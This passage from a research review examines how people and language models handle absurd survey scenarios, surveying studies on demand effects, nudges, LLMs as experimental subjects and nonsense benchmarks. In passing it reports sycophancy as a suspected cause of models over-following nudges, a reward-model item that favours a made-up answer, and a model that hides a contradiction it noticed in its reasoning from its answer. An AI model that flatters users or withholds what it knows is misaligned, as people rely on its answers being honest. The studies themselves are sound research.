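Both stories put recognisable people in situations that could occur, so participants have their own expectations about what would happen, for example that a body might not stop a trolley or that secrets come out. They have no such expectations about the sound of a smell. Participants are therefore more likely to override what a scenario stipulates when it is plausible than when it is absurd, though they may still do so if an absurd scenario includes ordinary details, such as the confused listeners in the echo item.

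### Answering questions that have no answer

Despite these difficulties, participants may still answer the question. In 1980, Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve reported that children tried to answer nonsensical questions without asking what the questions meant or showing any uncertainty. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) took up the subject in *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* because police officers and lawyers also ask children confusing questions. They joke that an adult colleague would probably think you needed a rest if you asked the question in their title.

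In *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000) asked children aged five to eight a mixture of sensible and nonsensical questions, some closed (yes-or-no) and some open. The children tried to answer three-quarters of the closed nonsensical questions but only a small proportion of the open ones. Three weeks later, the researchers asked the same children which questions had been silly, and they were nearly always right. They had probably noticed the problem at the time and answered anyway.

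Children may show a consistent bias when they answer questions they cannot understand. *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003) reports four experiments in which four- and five-year-olds tended to say "no" to incomprehensible questions but showed no such bias when they understood the question. Two-year-olds consistently tended to say "yes". Consistent answers therefore do not prove that anyone understood the question. Comparing conditions gives some protection, because a bias shared by the conditions cancels out.

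Adults also answer some unanswerable questions, though less often than children. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001), in *Interviewing children and adults*, told two short stories to 128 children aged five to nine and to 23 adults, then asked about details, half of which the stories had not supplied. Most people of every age said they did not know when an unanswerable question asked for a particular detail, but when it called for a yes or a no, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults gave one. The group of adults was small, and the questions were sensible ones that lacked an answer. Still, a seven-point scale is also a closed question, and participants who must tick a number cannot say "I don't know", as those adults could.

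Pollsters have asked much larger groups of adults about laws that do not exist. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about an imaginary Public Affairs Act, and many gave an opinion on it. In a later survey by HuffPost and the polling company YouGov, 9% agreed that the act should be repealed, 6% disagreed and 85% chose "unsure". Offering that option matters a great deal. In one earlier experiment, explicitly letting people say they had no opinion cut the share who offered one from 24% to 4%. In Britain, *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) also found that a significant minority of respondents would evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

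YouGov also ran a British version with randomly assigned wordings, which Jonathan Jones described in *The Spectator*. One group was asked only about repealing the act. Another was also told that some Conservative politicians wanted it repealed, and a third was told the same about Labour politicians. Naming a party appeared to shift answers along party lines, although the groups of party supporters were small. The act did not exist, so respondents could not know anything about it, but they could still use the party name, which was the only informative word in the question.

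The comparison with absurd scenarios is limited because participants in those scenarios know that the premise is false. Someone asked about the Public Affairs Act has no reason to suspect a trick, and guessing from the title or from a party's support is fairly sensible. In both cases, though, when the only options are substantive answers, people choose one, and their choice may follow whatever cue the wording offers.

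### The good participant

By the 1960s, psychologists knew that people who have agreed to be in an experiment will often follow even meaningless instructions. Martin Orne's *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962) describes his search for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches, and told them to keep working. After more than five hours, the experimenter gave up before they did. Orne then made the task worse. After each sheet, participants picked up a card that told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next. They still carried on for hours. When he asked them about it afterwards, they had usually given the work a meaning, such as a test of endurance.

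Orne also asked some acquaintances to do him a favour, and when they agreed, he asked for five press-ups. They typically replied "Why?" He asked others to take part in a short experiment and then made the same request. They typically replied "Where?"

Orne concluded that participants want to be good participants. They look for signs of what the experimenter hopes to find, which he called demand characteristics, and tend to act accordingly. Psychologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. An absurd scenario about photons and temporal shadows is clearly deliberate, so participants are presumably meant to play along. The direction of the expected result is much harder to guess, because a person who sees only the mirror that is 11 minutes late doesn't know that another version exists. Demand effects should therefore make people more willing to accept the premise without pushing them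 to rate either version higher.

Orne was present in person, while a participant in an online survey can click through unobserved. Even so, his results undermine the contrast between trained models and untrained people that the test relies on, because people who take part in research have in effect agreed to follow instructions.

### Reasoning about lakes of bleach

Participants who play along must still decide what to conclude. In *How people think about the truth of hypothetical impossibilities*, Byrne (2023) studied how people do this by asking them to judge sentences such as "if lakes were made of bleach, people would not swim in them". Each impossible premise appeared with an outcome and, elsewhere in the survey, with the opposite outcome. Every participant judged 24 sentences in random order.

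Byrne proposed that people treat an impossible premise just as they treat a possible one. They build a small mental model of a world like the real one except that, for example, people are made of steel. They then use what they know, such as that steel is hard and hard things do not bruise, to check whether the suggested outcome fits that world. It therefore seems true that steel people would not bruise, and false that they would bruise easily. On this account, the answer depends on people's ordinary knowledge, and Byrne chose her materials accordingly.

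| What ordinary knowledge offers | Example | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It settles the outcome | If lakes were made of bleach, people would (not) swim in them | True one way and false the other |
| It leaves the outcome open | If Plato were identical to Timaeus, Plato would (not) have a small nose | Could be true either way |
| It does not connect the outcome to the premise | If houses were made of spaghetti, their engines would (not) be noisy | False either way |
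| It supports two readings of the premise | If sheep and wolves were alike, they would (not) eat a lot of grass | Sometimes could be true either way |

In the first experiment, 49 people decided whether each sentence could be true or could be false, and their judgements followed the predicted pattern. In the second, 46 people rated each sentence from 0 (false) to 100 (true) in steps of 20. For premises like the lakes of bleach, the most common answers were 100 for one outcome and 0 for the other. Both outcomes most often got 0 for the spaghetti houses and 40 for Plato's nose. This second group was apparently less willing to say that either outcome was true than the first group had been to say that either could be. In the third experiment, 50 people answered simply true or false, with similar results. The fourth, with 40 people, introduced the sheep and wolves. Readers will imagine the animals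 grazing if they think of sheep-like wolves, but not if they think of wolf-like sheep.

These judgements conflict with a prominent view in logic, on which every conditional with an impossible premise is true, whatever its outcome. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this view and attributes people's contrary impressions to a bias. He argues that people compare how likely the outcome and its opposite are, given the premise, and reject one once they have accepted the other. Byrne replies that such a bias should stop people from ever accepting both, yet her participants often accepted both for Plato's nose. Whoever is right about the logic, her participants were clearly not accepting every sentence without thought or dismissing them all as nonsense.

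Her procedure did make cooperation easy. Participants read that everyday remarks like "if I were you" describe something impossible and can still "ring true". They didn't have to imagine being made of steel, or feel anything about it. In the second experiment, Byrne excluded two people who had rated 20 of the 24 sentences 0 and the other four 100. They were probably careless, particularly as the slider started at 0. But someone who thinks almost any claim about steel people is false would give much the same answers, so a rule for removing careless participants could also remove those who resist the scenario.

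Byrne's results suggest which absurd pairs people should rate differently. Ordinary knowledge gives people some basis for judging whether an outdated mirror is authentic, and the mirrors produced by far the largest effect. Such knowledge is little help in judging whether hearing smells or smelling sounds would make a person more powerful, so someone who reasons carefully about either should end up undecided, as with Plato's nose, and give both versions a middling rating. This explanation comes after the fact and rests on only three pairs, so it needs testing on new ones. It also does not explain the smell item's small but detectable effect, which may have another cause, such as the associations of the words.

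### What to expect from people

The evidence suggests that adults in a survey will mostly accept an absurd premise and reason from it with ordinary knowledge, drifting towards something more familiar where the premise gives them too little to work with. Their ratings should differ between versions of the question to the extent that ordinary knowledge gives them reason to rate the versions differently. The test is based on a different expectation, that people's answers will stay about the same across versions because they do not take the question seriously.

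Some people will still resist, and the ratings will not identify them. Suppose 70% of participants accept a premise and rate one version a full point higher than the other, while the remaining 30% ignore it and answer at random. The average effect is 0.7 points, the same as if everyone had accepted the premise and shifted their ratings by 0.7. The completion rate does not help either, because nearly everyone who has to choose a number will choose one.

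Researchers therefore need to measure resistance separately. Kim and colleagues' one-line question about how difficult a claim is to imagine could identify participants who struggled, but it would miss those who comfortably imagined something else. The best evidence of that is a description in their own words, as in the study by Lane and colleagues. An "I can't imagine this" option would let resisters identify themselves, and the experience with invented laws suggests that people would use it. However, this option can bias the comparison when the versions differ in difficulty. If 30% of participants opt out of the early echo and only 10% opt out of the simultaneous one, those who remain are no longer two random halves of the same group, and a difference in their ratings may reflect who stayed. Asking everyone for a rating first, and about their difficulty afterwards, avoids this problem.

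## What models are likely to do with an absurd instruction

The test also relies on the assumption that models will accept an absurd premise and react to it strongly because developers trained them to follow instructions. They might, but a model could also give nearly the same rating to both versions of a scenario, answer from ordinary knowledge as people do, or object that it has no feelings to report. Researchers have observed each of these behaviours, mostly in tasks unrelated to echoes or mirrors.

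### Taking the premise literally

Instruction tuning is one reason to expect strong reactions. Developers cannot have a person judge every response during training, so they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. A response that engages with the request usually scores higher than one that questions why it was asked. After many such comparisons, the model tends to supply whatever the prompt seems to call for. When a prompt describes hearing smells and then asks about power, it seems to call for a feeling about smells.

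This process can reward playing along with nonsense. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for mistakes in widely used tests, including RM-Bench, which checks whether reward models pick the better of two responses. One of its prompts is "Why can brown rice not speak correct English?" The response marked as better gives a made-up explanation, that "brown rice" is a hip-hop expression for people who act too cool to speak standard English. The response marked as worse points out that the question is nonsensical. For harmless prompts like this one, the test's makers took the "better" responses from GPT-4o without special instructions and the "worse" ones from GPT-4o instructed to be over-cautious, so their method assumed that engaging with the prompt was better. This is a single faulty item, but it shows how a preference for compliance can enter training without anyone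 choosing it.

Experiments on nudges provide evidence that models can react more strongly than people. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open, for example by marking one as the default. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a text version of a game that people had already played. The player chooses one of several baskets of hidden prizes. Uncovering any part of a basket's contents loses the player points, so a good player finds a valuable basket without losing too many points. In some rounds, the game offered one basket as a default, which the player could accept or decline.

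People chose that basket about 51% of the time when it was unmarked and 88% of the time when it was the default. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33% to 99%. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose much as people did in the unmarked rounds, but took the default essentially every time. In another version, the game suggested a basket at the start of the round. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time.

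Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were exceptions, ending up with the default basket about as often as people did. Unless it had seen examples of human play, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default when the game offered it, and chose that basket only later in the round. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini took it less than half as often as people did. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and most of the models earned about 179 points in rounds with a default, compared with 175 for people, so some of their extra sensitivity was sensible play. The late suggestions are better evidence of compliance, because models sometimes gave up a basket they had chosen for a worse one.

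Cherep and colleagues suspect that the models' excess sensitivity is partly due to sycophancy, a tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of the truth, though they did not test this. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor showing them examples of human play removed the excess. In a later article, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), they report that recent reasoning models sometimes come closer to human levels of sensitivity, but do so inconsistently and use a lot of computation.

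A model's sensitivity to nudges may not carry over to absurd premises. A nudge such as a default points the player to a particular basket, but "You can hear certain smells" does not point to any number on the scale, so a model that follows whatever the prompt highlights has no answer to follow.

### Why models' effects often look too large

Scenario experiments are closer to the test. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 154 of them, taken from 50 articles in five psychology and management journals, with GPT-4 in place of the participants. Each prompt asked GPT-4 to imagine being a person invited to take part in an experiment, then gave it the scenario and the original questions.

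GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the significant main effects, which are effects of a single feature of the scenario, and 47% of the significant interactions. Its effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the human ones. It also produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that the original studies had tested and not found. (An older model did much worse. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, could analyse only eight of the 14 studies they repeated with GPT-3.5, and reproduced three of the eight original results.)

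*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such comparisons, reports that the share of unexpected significant results was as high as 83% for some models. It also describes a comparison covering 70 American survey experiments, in which models again overestimated the effects. Those models predicted how groups of people would respond rather than answering as participants.

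These findings seem to contradict the twins' modest reactions to the mirrors, but part of the disagreement may come from the units. Peng and colleagues reported effects in points on the rating scale. Cui and colleagues converted theirs to correlations, which measure a shift relative to how much individual answers vary. Suppose people's ratings shift by 0.4 points between versions, with a standard deviation of 1.6. That is a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. If the models' ratings shift by only 0.3 points but have a standard deviation of 0.6, their shift is half a standard deviation, twice the human effect. Since model answers often vary less than people's, a model can be less sensitive than people in points but more sensitive in standardised units on the same item.

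The same narrow spread makes small differences easier to detect. Cui and colleagues also collected one and a half times as many answers from GPT-4 as the original studies had from people, which would make more small differences statistically significant. A high rate of significant results therefore doesn't mean that every scenario strongly affected GPT-4's answers.

### Giving nearly the same answer either way

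Some models give almost the same answer after a change that people consider enormous. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour so that the meaning changed. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave four models the same task.

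Several of the altered items are as absurd as anything in the Columbia survey. The instructions warned both people and models that some behaviours would seem bizarre but were not mistakes, and told them to assume the behaviour had happened.

| Original behaviour | Altered version | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |
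| Blocked his wife from leaving home or interacting with others | From leaving earth or interacting with aliens | −3.00, then −0.06 | −3.98, then −3.67 |
| Rescued an injured kitten from a tree | Rescued a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05, then 0.80 | 3.78, then 3.61 |
| Offered to help an elderly neighbour paint his house | Paint his dog | 3.22, then 0.24 | 3.36, then 2.78 |

Across all 30 items, the alterations moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points. They moved GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 by 1.18. The ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25, so this training made little difference.

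Schröder and colleagues explain this by the way models generalise. A model learns from sequences of words, so it should respond similarly to sequences that look alike, even if they mean different things. A sentence about shutting a lift door on someone elderly resembles many descriptions of rudeness, and swapping "neighbour" for "mosquito" leaves most of the wording unchanged. On this account, the model is rating the familiar sentence, and the altered word has little effect on the rating.

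The result is striking, but it exaggerates the likely gap for absurd scenarios. The researchers designed each alteration to change people's judgments, whereas the two smell versions give people little reason to judge differently. Some of the change in people's ratings may also come from participants who did not engage with the absurd version. People's average ratings for the aliens and the painted dog are close to zero, which a baffled participant might choose to express no opinion. When one version is ordinary and the other is absurd, neutral ratings of the absurd one create a large difference between conditions. In the Columbia items both versions are absurd, so neutral ratings would shrink the difference instead.

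A second mechanism also weakens reactions. A model may give an answer that lies between its reaction to the premise and whatever rating is typical for that sort of question. Suppose a full reaction would produce a 6 for one mirror and a 3 for the other, but the typical rating is 4 and contributes 60% of the answer. The model's ratings become

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6

The condition effect falls from 3 points to 1.2. The typical rating is the same in both versions, so it cancels out of the difference, leaving only the reaction multiplied by its share of the answer.

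The result is less predictable if a model always gives the most common human answer, because it can then either miss the effect seen in people or exaggerate it. For example, if 100 people see the first version and 30 answer 3, 40 answer 4 and 30 answer 5, their average is 4.0. If another 100 see the second version and the numbers are 15, 45 and 40, the average is 4.25. The most common answer is 4 in both cases, so the model shows no effect. If ten more people in the second group answered 5 instead of 4, the human average would rise only to 4.35, but the most common answer would become 5, and the model would show an effect of a whole point.

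Some models concentrate heavily on one answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) measured how eight models spread their answers to moral dilemmas over a seven-point scale. For a typical dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer about 98% of the time, and even DeepSeek-V3.2, the least concentrated model, did so about 69% of the time.

Digital twins may react weakly for another reason. The person's earlier answers fill most of a twin's prompt, so the prompts for two versions of a scenario are almost identical. If similar text tends to produce similar answers, the ratings should be almost identical too. Nobody has tested whether shortening the personal history makes twins more sensitive to absurd scenarios, although the experiment would be simple.

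### Falling back on what is usually true

A model can also read the premise correctly and still answer from habit or general knowledge. Instruction tuning, which makes models cooperative, contributes to this. People write correct, well-organised example responses for it, so models also learn to answer that way, which can conflict with what a user asks for.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The questions cover eight kinds of instruction that go against the usual pattern of training, such as requests for deliberate spelling mistakes or for computer code without comments. The researchers call the models' difficulty with these requests "cognitive inertia".

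The kind most relevant to absurd scenarios gives the model a false text and tells it to answer from that text alone. One passage about Sherlock Holmes states that H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The model must name Wells, without correcting anything, when asked who wrote the book. GPT-4.1, the model behind the Columbia twins, scored 64 out of 100 on the English questions of this kind and 55 on the Chinese ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 82 in English and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 85. (The category also includes at least one unrelated task, adding the letter b to the end of every word, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well models accept false premises.)

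GPT-4.1, which its developers tuned to follow instructions, scored 50 across all eight kinds of instruction, failing about half. It scored only 31 in English when told to get some easy questions wrong on purpose. These failures came from training rather than from independence of mind. Models that reason before answering generally did better. When the researchers drew 32 answers from each of five models and kept the best, four of the models scored near or above 90, which suggests that they could follow the instructions but often did not.

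The smell item has no true answer that a model could give out of habit, as it could with Conan Doyle, because there is no fact about how powerful someone who hears smells feels. The model might instead replace the premise with the nearest familiar thing and rate that. It might rate having unusually keen senses instead of hearing smells, or an old photograph instead of a mirror that runs 11 minutes late. Its ratings would then differ between versions wherever the familiar substitutes differ. Byrne's experiments suggest that people also use ordinary knowledge to reason about impossible premises, so a model that falls back on such knowledge could produce much the same condition effect as people. Researchers could not tell from average ratings whether the model had accepted the premise or replaced it.

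### Objecting to the question

Finally, the model might protest that smells make no sound or that, as an AI, it does not feel powerful or powerless. Early critics of GPT-3 complained that it never objected to absurd premises, as in the first reply, but some newer models often do.

The best-known current test is *BullshitBench v2* (2026), which a user called petergpt publishes on GitHub. It contains 100 plausible-sounding but meaningless questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One example, given in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the variation in a company's earnings came from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. According to Steel.dev, which tracks such tests, three models from different companies judge whether each response is clear pushback, a partial challenge that still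 engages with the question, or acceptance of the nonsense.

The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time. Not all other companies' models did the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model, whose results petergpt added on 7 May 2026, clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

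An analysis on the model-comparison site Arena concludes from Anthropic's lead that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that size alone does not give them this ability. Extra reasoning made most other companies' models worse at detecting nonsense. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. In *Inverse IFEval*, however, reasoning helped. These findings are compatible if reasoning makes a model better at doing what it is asked, whether or not the request makes sense.

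Tests of this kind can make models look worse than they usually are. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) is a set of 827 questions in Arabic, including some that are unanswerable and others that rest on false beliefs. People judged 17 models' replies. But the researchers had first tried questions on several models and kept the ones most likely to cause errors, adding some untested questions later. This selection is useful for studying mistakes, but it inflates the apparent rate of failure, as does French and Labiouse's advice to keep only the questions a program fails.

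A model may also identify a problem in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models challenge faulty premises when someone asks for a recommendation. In one of its examples, Alibaba's qwen3.5-plus correctly identified a contradiction in the request while reasoning but did not mention it in its answer. Similarly, in *Inverse IFEval*, Claude 4 Opus was given a multiple-choice question with no right option. It calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found that this was not among the choices, and picked 45 grams as a reasonable middle value.

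A rating scale can produce the same behaviour. The Columbia twins could not skip a question, so they could object only through the number they chose. To disclaim all feelings, a model might answer 1 to both versions, or 4 to both. Either pattern would produce a condition effect of zero, which is the result the researchers expected from a person who finds the question silly.

However, nonsense benchmarks are a poor guide to how often this happens. The invoice question is nonsense presented as a serious question, so a good adviser should object to it. An absurd scenario is openly make-believe, so a model that is excellent at spotting nonsense may still cooperate, for the same reason it can write a story about a talking mouse.

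### Reporting images on request

Language models readily report inner experience when asked about mental imagery. *Internal World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compares the answers that several Gemma and Llama models gave to two standard imagery questionnaires with those of 2,743 people in Florida, Poland and London. In one questionnaire, respondents picture various scenes and rate the vividness of 32 details from 1 to 5, for a total between 32 and 160.

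The models' ratings closely followed the persona prompt. The average total was 43 when the prompt described someone with aphantasia, an inability to form mental images, and 141 when it described someone with hyperphantasia, or exceptionally vivid imagery. These totals show that the model can produce ratings for almost any level of vividness on request, but not that anything became more vivid inside it.

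The researchers then looked at which ratings rose and fell together. They drew each questionnaire as a network, with its items as points and the associations between their ratings as lines. The human networks resembled one another across populations, with similar items in central positions and similar clusters. The models' networks showed little clustering and only weakly resembled the human ones, even when the model could see its earlier answers. Some of this may be due to how the researchers assembled each simulated population from a handful of imagery prompts. Still, it is much harder for a model to reproduce how people's ratings vary together than to follow an instruction to report vivid images, which it can do by rating everything 5.

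In absurd scenarios, an average rating of 6 for feeling powerful is therefore weak evidence that a model has imagined anything. A persona prompt can also get a model to report feelings that it might not report when answering as itself.

### Why obedience predicts no single result

Models given the same task differ greatly in how strongly they react. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some had also seen an AI-generated label judging each headline's accuracy. The researchers gave three models the same headlines and labels, along with a short description of each participant.

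The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Google's small Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Meta's even smaller Llama 3.2. All three companies had tuned their models to follow instructions. Models would therefore have seemed far more suggestible than people in a test of Llama alone, but less suggestible in a test of Gemma alone.

How far a given model shifts its answer also depends on what it would have answered anyway and on whether the question has a correct answer. Wang and Koch first recorded each model's rating of a moral dilemma, then presented an argument for a different rating. The models typically closed 30 to 50% of the gap when the new rating was one or two points away on the seven-point scale, but only 7 to 24% when it was at least four points away. This pattern largely disappeared on a small set of factual questions,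 and Qwen-3.7-Max never adopted the suggested answer to those.

For twins, imagining the scenario also conflicts with answering as a particular person. A twin that prioritizes the person might react to the choice of mirror as weakly as a bored participant would, but it would be just as obedient.

The claim that models are obedient is thus compatible with condition effects larger than, smaller than or about the same as people's. To turn it into a prediction, an experimenter has to specify which instruction the model will obey and how obeying it would change the ratings. For the mirrors, that means deciding in advance how much more authentic one mirror should feel than the other to a participant who has fully accepted the premise. Without that benchmark, the twins' shift of 0.56 points could reflect a mild reaction to a premise they accepted, a strong reaction diluted by a typical answer, or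 a sensible judgement about old photographs.

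## Writing the scenarios and the questions

The writer of an absurd scenario has to choose the premise, the other versions and the questions so that someone who accepts the premise would give different ratings from someone who ignores it. If both would give the same ratings, no later analysis can tell them apart.

### Choosing the kind of impossibility

Some absurd premises are stranger than others. A person could wash their hair with detergent, though few do. Nobody can wash it with a rainbow, but a cartoon could show someone doing so. Washing it with applause is harder to picture, even in a cartoon. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, call such events inconceivable, meaning they make no sense in any possible world if the words are taken literally. They wrote 70 sets of phrases. The phrases in each set share a beginning and have different endings, one for each kind of event.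 They asked 149 Americans to sort the phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense, their plainer word for inconceivable. Another 50 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely each event was.

| Kind of event | "Washing your hair with..." | Answers that matched the researchers' label | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | shampoo | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | detergent | 55% | 45.6 |
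| Impossible | a rainbow | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | applause | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they called impossible events nonsense 24% of the time. Yet they rated the two kinds as equally unlikely, so they were probably not sorting by likelihood alone. Hu and colleagues discuss two explanations. Impossible and inconceivable events may differ in kind, much as a computer program asked for the square root of "dog" rejects the word before doing any arithmetic. Or they may differ only in degree, by too little to show up on the slider. The researchers think the first explanation fits their results for people somewhat better, but they leave the question open.

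Participants can reason from an impossible premise, but an inconceivable one may stop them at the start. They may then change its meaning until it works, which Hu and colleagues call coercion. For example, levitating a feather with the number five becomes easy if "the number five" refers to a particular hair dryer. Hu and colleagues told their participants to read everything literally, but a survey that begins "You are an echo" can hardly give that instruction.

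The same phrases also separated the four kinds for language models. Hu and colleagues measured surprisal, which is higher the less a model expects an ending after a given beginning:

surprisal = −log P(ending | beginning)

In five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable scenarios. A simpler program that only counted word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did not separate the four categories. The models had therefore learned more than how often particular words occur together.

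### Related words can mislead a model

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They gave models without instruction tuning pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". A model passed if it gave the higher probability to the first sentence, since an explorer could conceivably hand out a parking ticket but a brake could not. Every model performed at chance or below when the impossible word was related to the rest of the sentence, as "brake" is to "car", and the possible word was not. The models did much better when the impossible word was also unrelated, such as "stamp".

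Larger models had the same problem. In one family of ten models, with up to 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), performance on the hardest pairs never rose above chance at any size or stage of training. The evidence is narrow, though. There were only 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and every impossible sentence had a lifeless thing doing something only a living thing can do.

These results seem to conflict with *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), in which Lepori, Hu and colleagues found that models distinguish such sentences well. The researchers examined the models' internal activity instead of their output probabilities. For each pair of phrases from the *Shades of Zero* set, they recorded this activity at the final full stop as a long list of numbers. They subtracted one list from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. The average points in a direction, for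 example from impossible towards probable, and they could classify a new pair of sentences by checking which lay further along it.

Lepori and colleagues then tried sentences from the set that Michaelov and colleagues had used. Probabilities again misled, but the internal directions separated the sentences reliably. The two findings are therefore compatible. Output probability depends on many things at once, including which words usually appear together, while the internal direction picks out the type of event. A model can represent the fact that brakes don't write parking tickets and still find "brake" the likelier word. (The studies also use different labels. Lepori and colleagues class a ticket-writing brake as inconceivable, not impossible.)

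A model's rating of an absurd scenario is also an output, so related words might affect it in the same way. Nobody has tested this on echoes or mirrors, but a writer can reduce the risk by choosing words for the two versions that are about equally related to the outcome question.

Lepori and colleagues also compared their directions with people's ratings of sentences. The direction separating impossible from inconceivable events was related mainly to how easy a sentence is to imagine and whether it brings objects or places to mind. This is a reason to prefer physically impossible premises to inconceivable ones, since a test of whether people will go along with an instruction should use instructions they are able to follow.

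Merely unlikely premises have a different weakness, because participants disagree about whether they are possible. In ratings that Lepori and colleagues reanalysed, everyone thought a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought a person could do so for five days, and 5% for five years. A scenario about five sleepless days would seem absurd to only about half the sample.

A participant who imagines a perception that nobody has, such as hearing smells, is still imagining herself as a human, so questions about her feelings make sense. If she imagines being a mirror, she has to invent a mind for it before she can say how authentic she feels, because a mirror has no feelings. One person may imagine a bored mirror and another a proud one, and their ratings will then differ because of the minds they invented rather than what the scenario describes.

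### Checking that the premise is absurd

Writers often misjudge whether readers will find a sentence nonsensical. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 sentences from researchers' collections of sentences meant to be nonsensical, impossible or at least very odd. People rated how much sense each one made, from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), and judged only 45.5% to be purely nonsensical. When they saw each sentence again after a short introduction written by a language model, the figure fell to 24.5%. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 after the introduction described lightning that made the figures in a painting seem to run.

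A writer can ask a separate group the same seven-point question before the main survey. Several people should rate each scenario, because raters in this study agreed only weakly. They should also see the whole text, since extra sentences can make a premise more sensible. For example, the Columbia echoes item describes puzzled listeners and explains why they are puzzled, while the smell item is a single sentence. A model would be a poor substitute for human raters, because the two small models that Olsen and Padó tested rated the sentences as much less sensible than people did.

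The smell item might not pass such a check. *A taste for words and sounds* (Colizoli, Murre and Rouw, 2013) describes a Dutch musician, SC, for whom most words and some other sounds set off tastes and smells. To her, the word *alsof* ("as if") tastes of soft ice cream, without the cold, and a bass drum alone is enough to set off a taste or smell. One version of the item, "You can smell certain sounds", is therefore a fair description of her life, but the other, "You can hear certain smells", is not, because her synaesthesia works in only one direction.

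People like SC are too rare to explain the quarter-point shift in people's ratings. Colizoli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.2% of people experience tastes from words, or about two of the 1,001 Columbia participants. Other kinds of synaesthesia are more common. Williamson, Bailey and Ward (2025), in *Increased prevalence of synaesthesia in musicians*, tested 1,003 participants for three of them: coloured letters, coloured sounds, and numbers or dates arranged in space. About half of the participants came from Prolific, the recruitment website that the Columbia researchers used. In the Prolific and university samples, 3.7% of non-musicians and 13.3% of those who had earned money performing music had at least one of the three.

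Even people without synaesthesia may not find the idea strange. Spence (2021) points out in *Musical Scents* that perfumers and musicians both talk of notes, chords and harmonies. He also describes a British television programme that played a tone and told viewers it would produce a pleasant country smell. Some viewers wrote in to say they had smelled hay or grass, and several complained of hay fever.

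A writer who wants to keep the smell item should ask participants at the end of the survey whether they have experienced or heard of anything like it. Asking earlier would tell them that the condition exists.

### Adding versions for comparison

The Columbia researchers compared each absurd version only with another absurd version. A condition effect of zero could therefore mean that participants ignored the premise, or that they accepted it and found the two versions alike.

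A version with no scenario can separate these possibilities. In the echo example, participants given this version would see only the outcome question, "How content are you with your existence?" If they average 5.2 and both echo groups average 4.0, the text clearly affected the echo groups' answers, and they found the two echoes alike. If all three groups average 5.2, most participants probably ignored the premise. This second conclusion is less certain, because people might imagine being an echo and find it about as satisfying as their own lives.

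A plausible version of an absurd scenario shows that the outcome question can detect a change, and about how large a change to expect from people who take a scenario seriously. It can also reveal substitution, where people imagine something plausible instead of the absurd scenario. For example, the plausible version of "You can hear certain smells" could be "You have an unusually good sense of smell." If people rate both the same, they may have imagined the same thing both times.

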